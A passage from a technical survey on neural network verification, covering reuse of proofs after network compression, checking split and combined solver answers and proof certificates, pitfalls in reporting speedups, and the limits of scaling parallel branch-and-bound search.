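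On the same MNIST architecture, the speedup stayed between 2.7 and 2.8 with up to 60% of the weights pruned, then fell to 1.09 at 70% and 0.97 at 80%. To predict when a network has changed too much for a speedup, Ugare and colleagues measure how much the hidden values change, as a fraction of their original size, on a set of test images. This takes little time, but the amount of change that removes the speedup depends on the network. At a change of 0.16, the fully connected network had lost almost all of its speedup, while the convolutional one still had a speedup of 1.48.

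FANC has the same limits as templates, including the slowdowns that Das and colleagues measured when few queries match. It gives no overall speedup when every pixel can change, because there are then too few queries per template. It is also incomplete, like the bound propagation it speeds up.

### Bounding the change in the output

A proof often establishes a larger margin than the query requires. Suppose a verifier has proved that the correct class beats every other class by at least 0.4 throughout an input region. If compressing the network changes this margin by at most 0.3 for any input in the region, the new margin is at least 0.1, so the new query is UNSAT and no search is needed.

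The limit of 0.3 must apply to the margin itself. If it applies to each class score separately, the correct class's score could fall by 0.3 while another rises by 0.3, reducing the margin to −0.2. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) proves the general rule for transferring a result from a pruned network to the original, and the same argument works in the other direction. If each score changes by at most τ, the proved margin must exceed 2τ, which is 0.6 here.

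Subtracting the two networks' output ranges bounds the change too loosely to be useful, because it ignores that both networks receive the same input. In the two-neuron example, interval arithmetic puts the old output between 0 and 4 and the new one, 1.05·h1 + h2, between 0 and 4.1, so subtraction puts the difference between −4 and 4.1. The true difference is 0.05·h1, which lies between 0 and 0.1.

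Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, avoided this by passing the difference itself through both networks, one layer at a time. If a value v and its weight w become v′ and w′, the change in their product is

w′v′ − wv = w′(v′ − v) + (w′ − w)v.

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight. At a ReLU neuron, the difference between the two outputs lies between zero and the difference between the two inputs, so a small difference stays small even if the neuron is unstable. In the example, the old proof gave y ≤ 2 and y changes by at most 0.1, so the new output is at most 2.1, below the limit of 2.5.

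If the limit is too loose, ReluDiff splits the input region along the input with the largest product of range width and a bound on the difference between the two networks' gradients. Paulsen and colleagues tested it on 842 properties of 49 networks whose weights they had cut from 32 to 16 bits. It proved 745, while the better of two single-network verifiers proved 413. On one ACAS Xu property, ReluDiff checked about 66,000 input pieces, compared with more than 66 million for ReluVal. On the largest MNIST network, it proved only 22 of 100 properties that let every pixel change slightly.

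These properties limited how far one output could change, so proving them does not prove robustness. On MNIST, they limited only the target label's score, which could change by at most 1. If the same limit held for every score, the old network's robustness proof would carry over to the new one only if it established a margin above 2.

A verifier can compare margins leaf by leaf and search again only where the margin is too small, but this is safe only for input splits. With neuron splits, an input may activate a neuron h1 in the old network but not in the new one. If the verifier settles the old "h1 inactive" leaf by its margin and searches only the "h1 active" leaf on the new network, it misses that input. After neuron splits, it should use the smallest margin over all the leaves or bound every leaf again.

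### When the old network is confident

In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) replaced ReluDiff's intervals with zonotopes. Their tool, VeryDiff, achieved median speedups of more than 10x in eight of nine comparisons on properties that limit how much the outputs change.

Tracking the difference did not help to prove that two networks always choose the same class. The old network may prefer its class by almost nothing, and then even a tiny change can reverse the choice. Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the old network is confident. If it gives a class a probability of at least δ, where δ is at least one half, that class's score exceeds every other score by at least

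ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

At δ = 0.6 this margin is about 0.405. If compression changes the margin by at most 0.3, the new network agrees with the old one wherever the old one is at least 60% confident. This guarantee can cover a large input region without a separate robustness proof for each image, but it establishes only that the networks agree, not that they are correct, since the old network may be confidently wrong.

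VeryDiff had a median speedup of more than 300x over α,β-CROWN on pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN. VeryDiff has no completeness guarantee because it splits only on inputs. The problem is also hard in the worst case, since finding an input on which two ReLU networks choose different classes is NP-complete.

Two methods extend this work. *SimCert* (2026) also tracks both networks together and pads the smaller one with zeros when compression has removed neurons. Its guarantee is probabilistic, so it can't replace a proof that covers every input. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) compares two runs of one network on different inputs, so it doesn't address changes to a network.

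Every new version needs a new bound on the difference. If two successive updates each change the margin by up to 0.3, the total change could be 0.6, which is more than an original margin of 0.4. Comparing the newest version directly with the verified one may give a tighter bound than adding up the changes.

### Checking old conflicts one by one

If the margin is too small, parts of the old proof may still hold. *MUC-G4* reduces each conflict from the original network to a minimal one, from which no constraint can be removed without losing the contradiction. It then checks whether each minimal conflict still holds on the compressed network. If it does, the solver can skip every branch that contains the conflict; otherwise, it searches that part again.

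On quantised ACAS Xu networks, at least 90% of the conflicts remained valid in every reported case. Removing a fifth of the connections from small MNIST networks invalidated more of them. At least 80% remained valid in 47.2% of cases, but fewer than 20% did in 16.7%. The average speedups were 14.1 for quantisation and 9.2 for pruning, though three pruned cases became much slower. These speedups may not carry over to a leading verifier, because the baseline was the developers' own plain solver, whose overall performance they acknowledge may be unsatisfactory.

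### Residual reasoning

Some verifiers merge neurons to make a smaller network whose output is at least as high as the original's for every input. If the smaller network never exceeds the permitted limit, neither does the original. If the solver finds a violation that does not occur on the original, the verifier restores some of the merged neurons and searches again. Residual reasoning, which Elboher, Cohen and Katz added to Marabou in 2022, keeps what the solver has already proved for the next search.

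The two-neuron example illustrates this idea with a constant instead of merged neurons. Replacing h2 with its upper limit of 2 simplifies the output to h1 + 2. The property is again y ≤ 2.5.

| Network | Fixed phases | Upper bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | none | 4 | open, split on h1 |
| Simplified | h1 inactive | 2 | proved, keep this fact |
| Simplified | h1 active | 4 | violation at x1 = x2 = 1, but the original gives 2 |
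| Original | h1 active | 3 | open, split on h2 |
| Original | h1 active, h2 inactive | 2 | proved |
| Original | h1 active, h2 active | 2 | proved |

The saved fact still holds because h1 is the same in both networks and the original output is never higher than the simplified one. Reusing it reduces the total from eight bounding steps to six. Searching the original network from the start would have taken only five, so simplification is worthwhile only if the smaller network is much faster to bound or settles the query by itself.

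A solver must translate a fact about a merged neuron before reusing it. Suppose the merged neuron's value is always at least as high as that of each neuron it replaced. If one of those neurons is active, the merged one must be active too, so a conflict that includes "merged neuron active" can still apply. A conflict that includes "merged neuron inactive" can't be applied just because one of the original neurons is inactive, since the merged neuron may still be active.

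Ordinary quantisation and pruning can raise a network's output for some inputs and lower it for others. Residual reasoning therefore does not carry a proof over to the updated network unless the verifier first establishes which network's output is higher.

### What each method can reuse

In the table, "complete" means that, given enough time, the method can still reach a SAT or UNSAT answer when reuse alone fails. The table also includes IVAN, which restarts from old splits, for comparison.

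| Method | What it reuses | What it must check again | Changes it tolerates | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver warm start | Search tree, bounds, cutting planes | Neuron limits if the region grows; all bounds and cuts if weights change | Input region; weights with less reuse | Yes, if the solver rechecks invalid bounds and cuts |
| FANC | Hidden-layer templates | Each template through the new later layers | Quantisation and pruning with the same layer sizes | No |
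| ReluDiff, VeryDiff | The old margin or confidence | The difference between the networks | Small weight changes | No; an inconclusive result needs a new search |
| SimCert | The original network's behaviour | The difference between the networks | Compression, including removed neurons | No; the guarantee is probabilistic |
| MUC-G4 | Minimal conflicts | Each conflict on the new network | Quantisation and pruning | Yes |
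| Residual reasoning | Facts proved on a simplified network | The order of the outputs and the matching of phases | Restoring merged neurons | Yes, with a complete solver |
| IVAN | Splits | The bound at every leaf | Weight changes with the same neurons | Yes |

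## Checking the combined answer and the claimed speedup

A program that splits queries, restarts workers and loads facts from earlier runs can go wrong in more ways than a single solver, so it makes sense to check its answer before measuring its speed.

### Combining the answers

A split query is SAT if any part has a genuine counterexample, UNSAT if every part is UNSAT, and otherwise unknown.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* that at least one popular verifier broke this rule. They computed the exact safe radius of small networks and then tested larger radii, where the answer must be SAT, but the verifier sometimes returned UNSAT. When a query listed several alternative forbidden outputs, one of its routines checked them in turn and returned only the last result. For an image of a 3, it could find a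 counterexample classified as an 8 and still return UNSAT because the final check, for a 9, was UNSAT. The developers have since fixed the bug. A test for this kind of error is to plant a known counterexample in each part in turn and run the parts in different orders, checking that the answer is always SAT.

The next check is that every part has an answer. With two-way splits, each leaf at depth d gets a share of 1/2^d, and the shares of a complete tree add up to 1. In the two-neuron example, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If the scheduler loses one of the deeper leaves, the sum falls to 3/4. Losing one leaf and counting another at the same depth twice would leave the sum at 1, so each part also needs its own identifier.

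There must also be no gap between neighbouring parts. If one part requires x1 < 0 and the other x1 > 0, neither contains x1 = 0. Rounding can also create a gap, for example if one file stores a boundary of one third as 0.333 and the other stores it as 0.334. The checker should replay the splits from the root and confirm that both sides of each split include the same stored boundary value.

A timeout, crash, missing file or numerical warning never counts as UNSAT. The affected part of the query stays unknown until a solver returns an explicit answer.

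For a SAT answer, the checker should confirm that the input lies in the permitted region and run it through the real network. Tolerances can make a true property appear false. In the two-neuron example, the property y ≤ 2 is true, and y reaches exactly 2 at x1 = 1. If the checker accepted x1 = 1.00001, y would be 2.00002.

The 2026 competition allows no tolerance on the input. Ladner and colleagues compute the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output meets the forbidden condition only to within 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the organisers don't use that result to mark another tool's UNSAT answer as wrong.

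Verifiers sometimes give false SAT answers. Troxell and colleagues built 225 provably UNSAT queries, and Marabou returned SAT on five of them, NeuralSAT on two and nnenum on one. In a parallel run, the scheduler should validate a counterexample before it stops the other workers. If the counterexample fails the check, the part of the query that produced it is still unsolved.

Before loading an inherited conflict or template, the program should check that the conditions for reusing it hold. It can also check conflicts against known counterexamples. If a counterexample has all the phases that a conflict rules out, the conflict is false. Rerunning a sample of UNSAT queries without reuse can reveal other errors.

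Even a correctly combined answer is subject to the solver's rounding errors. Many verifiers also assume the network uses exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) tested verifiers on networks with planted backdoors that the verifiers should have found. Each of ten verifier configurations gave unsound results for at least two of five kinds of attack.

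### Joining UNSAT results into one proof

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but solvers normally give no proof of an UNSAT answer. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extends Marabou to save a proof tree for an UNSAT answer, which a much simpler program can check. Each leaf stores the multipliers that combine its constraints into a contradiction.

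For the two-neuron query with y > 2.5 forbidden, the three leaves could store the following:

| Leaf | What the phases give | Constraints to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 inactive | y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | ½ of x1 ≤ 1 and ½ of −x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | y = x1 + x2 | x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| h1 active, h2 active | y = 2·x1 | Twice x1 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |

Each result contradicts y > 2.5. The last two leaves differ only in the phase of h2 and cover both phases, so together they prove that h1 can't be active. The first leaf proves that h1 can't be inactive, so no counterexample exists.

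The checker starts at the root and does four things:

1. Confirm that the root contains the original query.
2. At each split, confirm that the branches are the two phases of a neuron in the query.
3. Confirm that every extra bound, such as the straight-line bound in the first row, follows from a permitted rule.
4. At each leaf, add up the constraints and confirm the contradiction.

Marabou's proofs for 113 UNSAT queries about ACAS Xu had more than 1.46 million leaves, of which 77 failed the check. cvc5, a slower solver that uses more reliable arithmetic, proved each of those 77 leaves UNSAT in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers were right, although some of its proofs were flawed.

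Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. Isac and colleagues had turned off the kinds of bound propagation that could not yet record proofs, so the overhead may be larger compared with the full solver. Marabou also simplified each query before it started recording, and the proof does not cover that step.

PICID, the group's later tool, does the same with parallel workers. Isac and colleagues have each worker write its proof to a shared file, and each proof assumes the phases that define that worker's part. Once every worker has returned UNSAT, one of them adds the final steps that combine the parts. If PICID can't justify a step, it marks a "hole" in the proof, which another solver must fill. An independent checker accepted over 99.9% of the proofs.

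The checker may itself contain errors, so *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a certified one. The certified checker's data format requires a query at the root and a contradiction at each leaf, but it must still confirm that the contradictions are valid.

### Averages and timeouts

Once the answers are right, the running times have to be summarised, and different averages can give opposite conclusions. Suppose an old and a new method solve five queries:

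| Query | Old method (s) | New method (s) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 5 | 400 | 800 | 0.5 |
| Total | 450 | 829 | 0.54 |

The arithmetic mean of the speedups is 3.5. The geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is 2.1. The ratio of total times is 0.54, so the new method takes almost twice as long to finish all five queries.

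The ratio of totals is the right figure for someone who has to solve the whole set, but one hard query can determine it. The geometric mean describes the typical ratio, and in it a doubling and a halving cancel out. The arithmetic mean of speedups is the least useful because the result depends on which time is divided by which. If we divide new times by old ones instead, the mean is 0.77, which suggests a speedup of only 1.3 from the same data.

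Now suppose the time limit is 600 seconds, so the new method times out on query 5. PAR-2 counts an unsolved query as twice the limit, here 1,200 seconds. The mean PAR-2 score is then 90 for the old method and about 246 for the new one. The table shows how the apparent speedup changes with how this timeout is counted.

| Treatment of query 5 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Ratio of totals |
|---|---|---|---|
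| True time, 800 s | 3.5 | 2.1 | 0.54 |
| Left out | 4.25 | 3.0 | 1.72 |
| Counted as 600 s | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.72 |
| Counted as 1,200 s | 3.5 | 1.9 | 0.37 |

Leaving out query 5 makes the new method look 1.72 times as fast overall, because it removes the one query on which the new method was slower. Comparing only queries that both methods solved always risks hiding a slowdown like this. It can also hide an improvement. If the old method had timed out and the new one had taken 400 seconds, the comparison would omit a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

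A ratio of PAR-2 scores, like the PAR10 ratios for solver settings, depends on the penalty for unsolved queries. It is better to report how many queries each method solved and the times on the queries both solved, with PAR-2 as a summary.

Runs that stop early without an answer can also distort an average. Troxell and colleagues counted timeouts as 600 seconds. On 31 queries that they built from exact safe radii, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT each proved 19, but α,β-CROWN averaged 242 seconds and PyRAT averaged 99. Twelve full timeouts alone would bring the average to 232 seconds, so at least seven of PyRAT's unsolved runs must have ended early or been left out. PAR-2 would give all 12 unsolved runs the same penalty.

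### The 27-fold artefact

A comparison can also fail because the two methods do different amounts of work. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin compared branch-and-bound on one graphics processor with a version that splits the stored weights between two. In early runs, the two-device version appeared to have a 27-fold advantage. The paper gives no unit for this figure, so it may refer to memory rather than time.

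The single-device version automatically enlarged its batches and removed some sub-queries mid-round. The two-device version had both features turned off because the devices must exchange weights in step. The two versions therefore processed different workloads.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin added a setting that makes the single-device version follow the same steps, with a fixed batch size and no removal of sub-queries during a round. It also turns off early stopping. The advantage then disappeared:

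| Network and batch size | Sub-queries | Rounds | Peak memory, one device (MB) | Peak memory, each of two (MB) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 512 | 6,236 | 10 | 211.7 | 215.7 | 0.98 |
| MNIST, 4,096 | 49,888 | 10 | 1,537.3 | 1,541.4 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, 64 | 130 | 5 | 960 | 930 | 1.03 |

The two MNIST rows also show how easily such an error can occur. Both runs took ten rounds on the same network, but the run with the larger batch used 7.3 times as much memory on one device.

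Logging the number of sub-queries in every run would reveal a mismatch like this. A difference is legitimate if the new method is meant to shrink the search tree, but dividing the weights should leave the tree unchanged. The matched runs isolate the effect of dividing the weights, but they are done with features turned off that someone using a single device would keep on. A fair evaluation therefore needs a second comparison, with each version at its best settings.

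### What to hold equal

The two methods being compared should use the same solver version, queries and bounding method. The baseline for a parallel solver should be the fastest single-worker solver available, since the parallel program may run slowly on one worker.

**Cores and time limit.** Under a one-hour wall-clock limit, eight cores get eight hours of CPU time and a single core gets one. This is a fair way to compare how soon the answer arrives. A comparison meant to show how best to use the processors should also give the single core eight hours per query.

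A run with eight workers at 8 GB each has 64 GB of memory in total. If the single-worker run has only 8 GB and runs out, part of the apparent speedup comes from the extra memory.

**Startup time.** Ladner and colleagues measured startup overheads from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT. Suppose a query takes 10 seconds to solve on one worker and 2 seconds on eight. The solving speedup is 5, but adding 10.9 seconds of startup to both times reduces the overall speedup to about 1.6. Both figures are useful if the evaluation labels them clearly.

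The comparison should include the time spent training a selector, tuning settings or making templates. An evaluation that excludes this time should at least report it separately.

### When reuse pays for itself

Incremental methods also have an initial cost to recover. Suppose a first run takes 100 seconds, and saving its search tree or conflicts adds 10%. Each later run then takes 40 seconds instead of 100. After n runs, the total is 100n seconds without reuse and

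110 + 40(n − 1)

seconds with it.

| Runs | Without reuse (s) | With reuse (s) | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 200 | 150 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 500 | 270 | 1.85 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 470 | 2.13 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 2,070 | 2.42 |

Reuse saves time overall from the second run onward, because a single later run saves 60 seconds and the overhead was only 10 seconds. The overall speedup approaches 2.5 as the number of runs grows but stays below it, so a paper that reports only the later runs overstates the gain for a short series.

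Even if many first runs are never followed by another, saving the data reduces total time as long as there is more than one later run for every six first runs. If the first run served only to create reusable data, all 110 seconds count as overhead. Reuse then saves time only from the second later run, when the total is 190 seconds with reuse and 200 without.

### What the annual competition measures

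VNN-COMP holds many of these conditions equal. In 2026, each team chose one of three cloud machines that cost the same to rent:

| Machine | Virtual cores | Memory (GB) | Graphics processor | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 | V100, 16 GB | 0 |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 | none | 3 |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 | A10G, 24 GB | 10 |

The proposer of each benchmark sets the time limits for its queries, which can total at most six hours per benchmark. The 186 ACAS Xu queries therefore get 116 seconds each, and the 1,080 queries of a language benchmark get 20 seconds each. The organisers adjust the limits for each tool's startup time.

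A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores zero. The organisers then scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. A missing counterexample counts as an incorrect result, which probably explains most of the 955 incorrect results for Agate, since it had no SAT answers accepted.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the organisers dropped the time bonus in 2025, so speed within the time limit no longer earns points. On an ACAS Xu query, a tool that takes 2 seconds gets the same points as one that takes 110 seconds, while one that needs 120 seconds gets none.

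The results can't show how a tool scales, because each year a tool runs on only one type of machine and never with different numbers of workers. Comparing different tools on different machines doesn't isolate the effect of the hardware, since their algorithms also differ. Comparing the same tool across years has a similar problem. PyRAT moved from the 64-core machine in 2025 to one with a graphics processor in 2026 and came third both times, but the software, benchmarks and competitors had also changed.

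The competition also runs each query separately, so it does not measure what a tool could gain by reusing work between queries. Ladner and colleagues list a batch-processing mode as an idea for future years.

The evaluation platform is also public, and anyone can run it on their own server. One could measure scaling by using it to run a single tool on the same queries with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 cores.

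## Where more processors stop helping

Wu and colleagues ran gg-Marabou, their cloud version of Split-and-Conquer, with up to 1,000 workers. They used the same five UNSAT ACAS Xu queries as in their comparison with the ordinary version, all solvable on four cores within two hours. They split the queries by input ranges, ran each one three times at every worker count, and used the median time because network delays vary from run to run.

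The mean time over the five queries fell steadily up to a little over a hundred workers, then levelled off once a run took only a few minutes. The steady fall is a straight line on the paper's graph. The axes are presumably logarithmic, so each doubling of the workers cut the time by the same factor, which may have been less than two.

A query that takes four cores the full two hours needs eight core-hours of work. Divided perfectly, that work would take 288 seconds on 100 workers and 29 seconds on 1,000. So the gains faded when little work was left to divide, and a much harder query might have kept all 1,000 workers busy. The selection left out such queries, although they are the ones people would rent 1,000 workers to solve.

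The experiment shows that a hundred workers can help on this kind of network, but five queries are too few to show how typical that is. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, which suits input splits. On Wu and colleagues' image networks, by contrast, eight cores with input splits solved fewer queries than one core. The test also had no SAT queries, and the mean of five runtimes depends heavily on the slowest. Wu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

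Later tests with hundreds of workers on one query are hard to find. PICID's parallel runs used 16 cores, and *FocusBranch* used four graphics processors. These counts are not comparable, because one graphics processor does the work of many cores. Neither experiment used enough processors to show where the gains end.

### Work that only one worker can do

Suppose a fraction s of the single-worker time goes into steps that the workers can't share. With p workers, the speedup is then at most

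1/(s + (1 − s)/p).

This is Amdahl's law. However large p becomes, the speedup stays below 1/s.

| Share that can't be divided | 16 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 13.9 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 15.8 | 91.0 | 500 | 1,000 |

If a query takes one worker an hour and 5% of that work can't be divided among workers, going from 100 workers to 1,000 saves 31 seconds. It also increases the rented time from 6 worker-hours to 51.

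In a verifier, this share can include loading the network, the first bound propagation and the choice of the first splits. Davis and colleagues report a hard query where lookahead cut the time from 538 seconds to 66, of which the lookahead itself took 7. If extra workers didn't shorten the lookahead, they could never bring the total below 7 seconds. Even so, if the rest of both runs divided perfectly, the run with lookahead would stay faster until both had about 68 times the original processors. Workers could also shorten the lookahead by testing the candidate neurons in parallel.

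### The longest chain of splits

A solver normally bounds a sub-query before splitting it, so a leaf can't be processed until every node above it has been bounded. Let W be the total time to bound all the nodes and D the time to bound those on the longest path from the root. With p workers, the search takes at least W/p and at least D. If no worker is idle while a sub-query is waiting, the search takes at most W/p + D.

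The possible speedup therefore depends on the tree's shape as well as its size. A balanced tree of 1,023 nodes has ten levels, so if each node takes one second, the speedup can reach 102. If one branch of every split needs no further splitting, a tree with the same number of nodes has 512 levels, and the speedup stays below 2 with any number of workers.

Lai and Sahni (1984), in *Anomalies in Parallel Branch-and-Bound Algorithms*, simulated the effect on two optimisation problems: packing the most valuable set of objects into a knapsack with a weight limit, and finding the shortest round trip through 20 cities. In each round, p processors expanded the p most promising open nodes. The table gives averages, with speedup measured in rounds.

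| | Knapsack, 50 objects | Knapsack, 100 objects | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds on 1 processor | 363 | 2,814 | 3,974 |
| Speedup on 16 | 6.0 | 10.6 | 15.3 |
| Speedup on 128 | 7.3 | 23.7 | 85.4 |
| Speedup on 512 | 7.3 | 27.1 | 177.5 |
| Rounds on 512 processors | 50 | 100 | 19 |

Each level of the knapsack tree decides one object, so a full path has 50 or 100 splits, depending on the problem. The number of rounds stopped falling at almost exactly those values. The larger problem had about eight times the work but only twice the depth, so it could use more processors.

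Suppose doubling the processors is worthwhile only if it gives a speedup of at least 1.66. These averages then justify 4 processors for the small knapsack problem, 8 for the large one and 64 for the round trip. Lai and Sahni suggest putting any more processors into groups that each expand a single node faster. On the large knapsack problem, 16 groups of 8 would be faster than 128 separate processors if each group were more than 2.2 times as fast as one processor. A verifier that bounds each sub-query on a graphics processor uses its hardware similarly.

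Time limits create another chain. In Split-and-Conquer, a part that appears after j timeouts in a row can't start until all those limits have run out. With gg-Marabou's first limit of 5 seconds and growth factor of 1.5, the earliest start is

10·(1.5^j − 1) seconds.

That is 41 seconds after four timeouts and 246 seconds after eight, even if hundreds of workers are free. This may be one reason why gg-Marabou's runtime levelled off at a few minutes, though Wu and colleagues do not report how many timeouts occurred in a row. Splitting the query into more parts at the start would shorten this chain of timeouts.

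Solvers that learn conflict clauses can also have chains of dependency between branches, because they derive some clauses from earlier ones. In *Resolution and Parallelizability* (2013), Katsirelos, Sabharwal and colleagues studied this in Boolean satisfiability. They took finished proofs of 154 UNSAT problems and computed how quickly k processors could have derived the same clauses if the proof were known in advance. Some proofs had points where everything later depended on a single clause. For one planning problem, whose proof had about 100,000 clauses, the time fell almost linearly up to about 64 processors and was nearly flat after 1,024. Across all the problems, efficiency dropped sharply beyond 128 processors.

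These were best cases, but their correlation with the speedups measured on eight processors was 0.51. The result is most relevant to verifiers that learn clauses, such as VeriStable and PICID, because in plain branch-and-bound one branch does not depend on what the solver found in another.

### Idle workers

A search starts with one query, so most workers in a large group have nothing to do at first. If every split leaves both halves open, 1,000 workers need ten rounds of splitting before each has a sub-query. Solvers close some halves immediately, so it usually takes longer. If the number of open sub-queries grows by only 20% a round, it takes 38 rounds, and at 10% it takes 73. Fixing the phases of ten neurons before the search creates 1,024 parts immediately, but many of them may lie under a node that a single bounding step would have closed.

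Workers run out of work again at the end. If each worker gets one part, the efficiency is the mean solving time divided by the longest, and with more parts there is a greater chance that one takes very long. As an illustration, suppose the times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones increasingly rare. The longest of p parts then takes on average

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/p

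times the mean. This is 2.7 for 8 parts, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000, so efficiency falls from about 0.37 to 0.19 and then 0.13. On the same total work, ten times as many workers (1,000 instead of 100) would give a speedup of only 6.9. Splitting the slow parts again helps, but the calls that time out first are wasted.

Start-up time also matters more as each worker's share of the work shrinks. An hour of work divided among 1,000 workers is 3.6 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues measured start-up overheads of 0.9 to 10.9 seconds in the 2026 competition. The speedup could be about 800 times with the shortest overhead but only about 250 times with the longest, when each worker would spend three quarters of its time starting up. gg-Marabou added little overhead, but Wu and colleagues checked this only with up to 16 workers.

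### Repeated work

A single solver can learn a fact once and use it in every later branch, but separate workers may each have to learn it again. Suppose one worker needs 100 minutes for a query, including 20 minutes to learn facts that every part of the query needs. If the workers share nothing and the other 80 minutes of work divide evenly, p workers need 20 + 80/p minutes. With 16 workers that is 25 minutes, a speedup of 4, and CPU time rises from 100 minutes to 400. With 1,000 workers the speedup is still just under 5, but CPU time reaches 335 hours. Repeated work limits the speedup just as work done by only one worker would, but it also adds CPU time because every worker has to do it.

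The combined losses can be large in Boolean solvers. Katsirelos and colleagues report that the best parallel solvers in a 2011 competition were on average about three times as fast on 32 cores as on one, an efficiency of roughly 0.1. Sharing clauses reduces the repetition, but sending and checking them takes time. In Katsirelos and colleagues' own parallel solver, each copy shared only about 5% of the clauses it learned. Better sharing would not remove the whole loss, because the chains of dependent clauses would remain.

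Bad splits near the root cause repetition even in solvers that learn nothing, because both sides then contain nearly the same search.

### Processors against exponential growth

If each extra unstable neuron doubles the search tree, k extra neurons multiply the work by 2^k. A thousand perfectly efficient workers can then offset about ten extra neurons (log2(1,000) ≈ 10) in the same time, and a million can offset only about 20. At an efficiency of 0.5, a thousand workers offset about nine.

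Doubling is the worst case, and most trees grow more slowly. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* describes how solvers tighten the bounds after each split to limit this growth. A split can also settle the phases of other neurons, which Duong and colleagues use in VeriStable. If each split settles one other neuron on average, the tree has half as many levels. Each extra neuron then multiplies the work by about 1.4, and a thousand workers make up for 20 extra neurons.

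With few inputs, geometry sets a much lower limit. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron changes phase along a flat boundary through the input space, and n boundaries in d dimensions create at most

1 + n + C(n, 2) + ... + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n neurons. For 50 neurons and five inputs, this allows about 2.4 million combinations of phases, compared with 10^15 if every combination could occur. A 51st neuron raises the limit by 11%, not 100%. The limit grows a thousandfold only when the layer reaches about 196 neurons. For deeper networks with n neurons in each hidden layer, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give a limit that grows like n^(hd), where h is the number of hidden layers. Geometry is no help for a layer of 50 neurons that reads a 784-pixel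 image, because all 2^50 combinations may then be possible.

The ACAS Xu network in the query that Bak and colleagues solved on a 48-core server has 300 neurons, but their verifier followed only 484,555 sets to the output, about 2^19. That is an average growth of 4.5% per neuron, and at this rate a thousand workers would offset the growth from 158 more neurons. The rate comes from one query on a network with five inputs, so it will not carry over to image classifiers.

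Users can easily measure the growth on their own queries by widening the input region in small steps and recording the numbers of unstable neurons and sub-queries at each step. If ten more unstable neurons double the number of sub-queries, twice as many workers can cover the increase, but if they multiply it several hundredfold, tighter bounds or better splits are more realistic.

### When extra workers help too much, or do harm

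The limits so far apply to searches in which extra workers leave the total work unchanged or increase it. Sometimes extra workers also change which parts of the tree the solver visits. Lai and Sahni proved that, for any two numbers of processors, there are problems on which using the larger number speeds up or slows down the search by an arbitrarily large factor.

Suppose the left branch of a SAT query has 1,000 nodes and no counterexample, while the right branch leads to a counterexample in two steps. Counting the root, one depth-first worker that starts on the left needs 1,003 steps. Two workers that take one branch each need three, a speedup of about 334.

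Adding a worker can also slow the search down. Suppose one best-first worker, running alone, would reach a counterexample in five steps without opening a second branch. If another worker opens that branch and its sub-queries look more promising, both workers may spend 100 steps there before returning to the first branch, even though the second contains no counterexample. A scheduler can prevent this by having one worker search in exactly the order it would follow alone while the others search elsewhere. Apart from overhead, the parallel run is then never slower than the single worker.

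Such anomalies were rare in Lai and Sahni's simulations. None occurred on the 100 small knapsack problems or the 45 round trips, and six occurred on the 60 large knapsack problems. In the most extreme case, the search took 7,510 rounds on one processor, 513 on two and 3,346 on four. Adding the second processor made the search 14.6 times faster, but going from two to four made it 6.5 times slower.

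Li and Wah (1984), in *How to Cope with Anomalies in Parallel Approximate Branch-and-Bound Algorithms*, also found that anomalies were infrequent when the search had to find the best solution, but frequent when an approximate one was enough. A SAT query is probably closer to the second case, because the solver can stop at any counterexample. That fits the erratic times in Bak and colleagues' tests, where going from one thread to 12 on six cores made the solver 47 times as fast on one network and slower on another.

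A solver can't stop early on an UNSAT query. If its choice of splits doesn't depend on search order, every order produces the same tree, and p workers can't be more than p times as fast unless they also gain from extra memory. Search order does affect the tree if the solver learns clauses, uses earlier results to choose splits, or divides subproblems that time out. A speedup above p then usually means that the parallel run searched a smaller tree. One worker could have searched the same tree by taking the p workers' steps in turn.

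### What complexity theory rules out

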